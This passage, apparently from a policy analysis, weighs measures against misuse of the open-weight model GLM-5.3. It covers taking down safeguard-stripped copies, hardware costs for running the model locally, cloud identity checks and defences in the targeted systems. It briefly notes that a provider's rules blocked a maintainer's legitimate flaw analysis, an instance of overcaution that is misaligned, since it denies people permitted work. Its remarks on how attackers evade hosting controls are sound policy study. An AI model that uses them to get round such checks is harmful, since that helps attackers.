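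Sites that distribute models can remove versions that people have stripped of safeguards. Many of these are easy to find because their makers advertise what they have done. Casper and colleagues link to ordinary keyword searches on Hugging Face that find them. Removal would deter casual wrongdoers, but it would also inconvenience safety researchers who need such versions, and uploaders could rename them or move to another site.

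The security review in GLM-5.3's licence gives Z.ai some influence over the biggest companies that host the model for customers, but none over smaller hosts or private copies.

Attackers who can't run a large model at home have to rent machines, which gives cloud companies influence over them. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. (The figure of 320 billion in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* is the size of Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash.) Cornelißen lists compressed versions from 217 to 801 gigabytes, and calculates that a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, costing a little over €10,000, could barely load a moderately compressed one. A criminal group could afford that computer, though most hobbyists couldn't.

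Identity checks by cloud companies would limit attackers who search through hundreds of variants of a large model more than attackers who edit its weights, because running that many variants takes many machines, and a large rental is easier to notice. The companies would also have to start inspecting what customers run, which would undermine the privacy of honest customers.

Defences in the systems that attackers target work even if no one controls the model. If a company has fixed a software flaw, it doesn't matter whether the attacker used GLM-5.3, a jailbroken closed model or no AI. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used. These measures don't restrict what attackers can do with a model, but they make any harmful help it gives less useful.

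Cornelißen points out that any organisation with enough computing power can now use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own code without being restricted by a provider's rules. Such rules had recently stopped one open-source maintainer from using a commercial model to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. Somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get it installed, and much old software no longer has anyone to do this.
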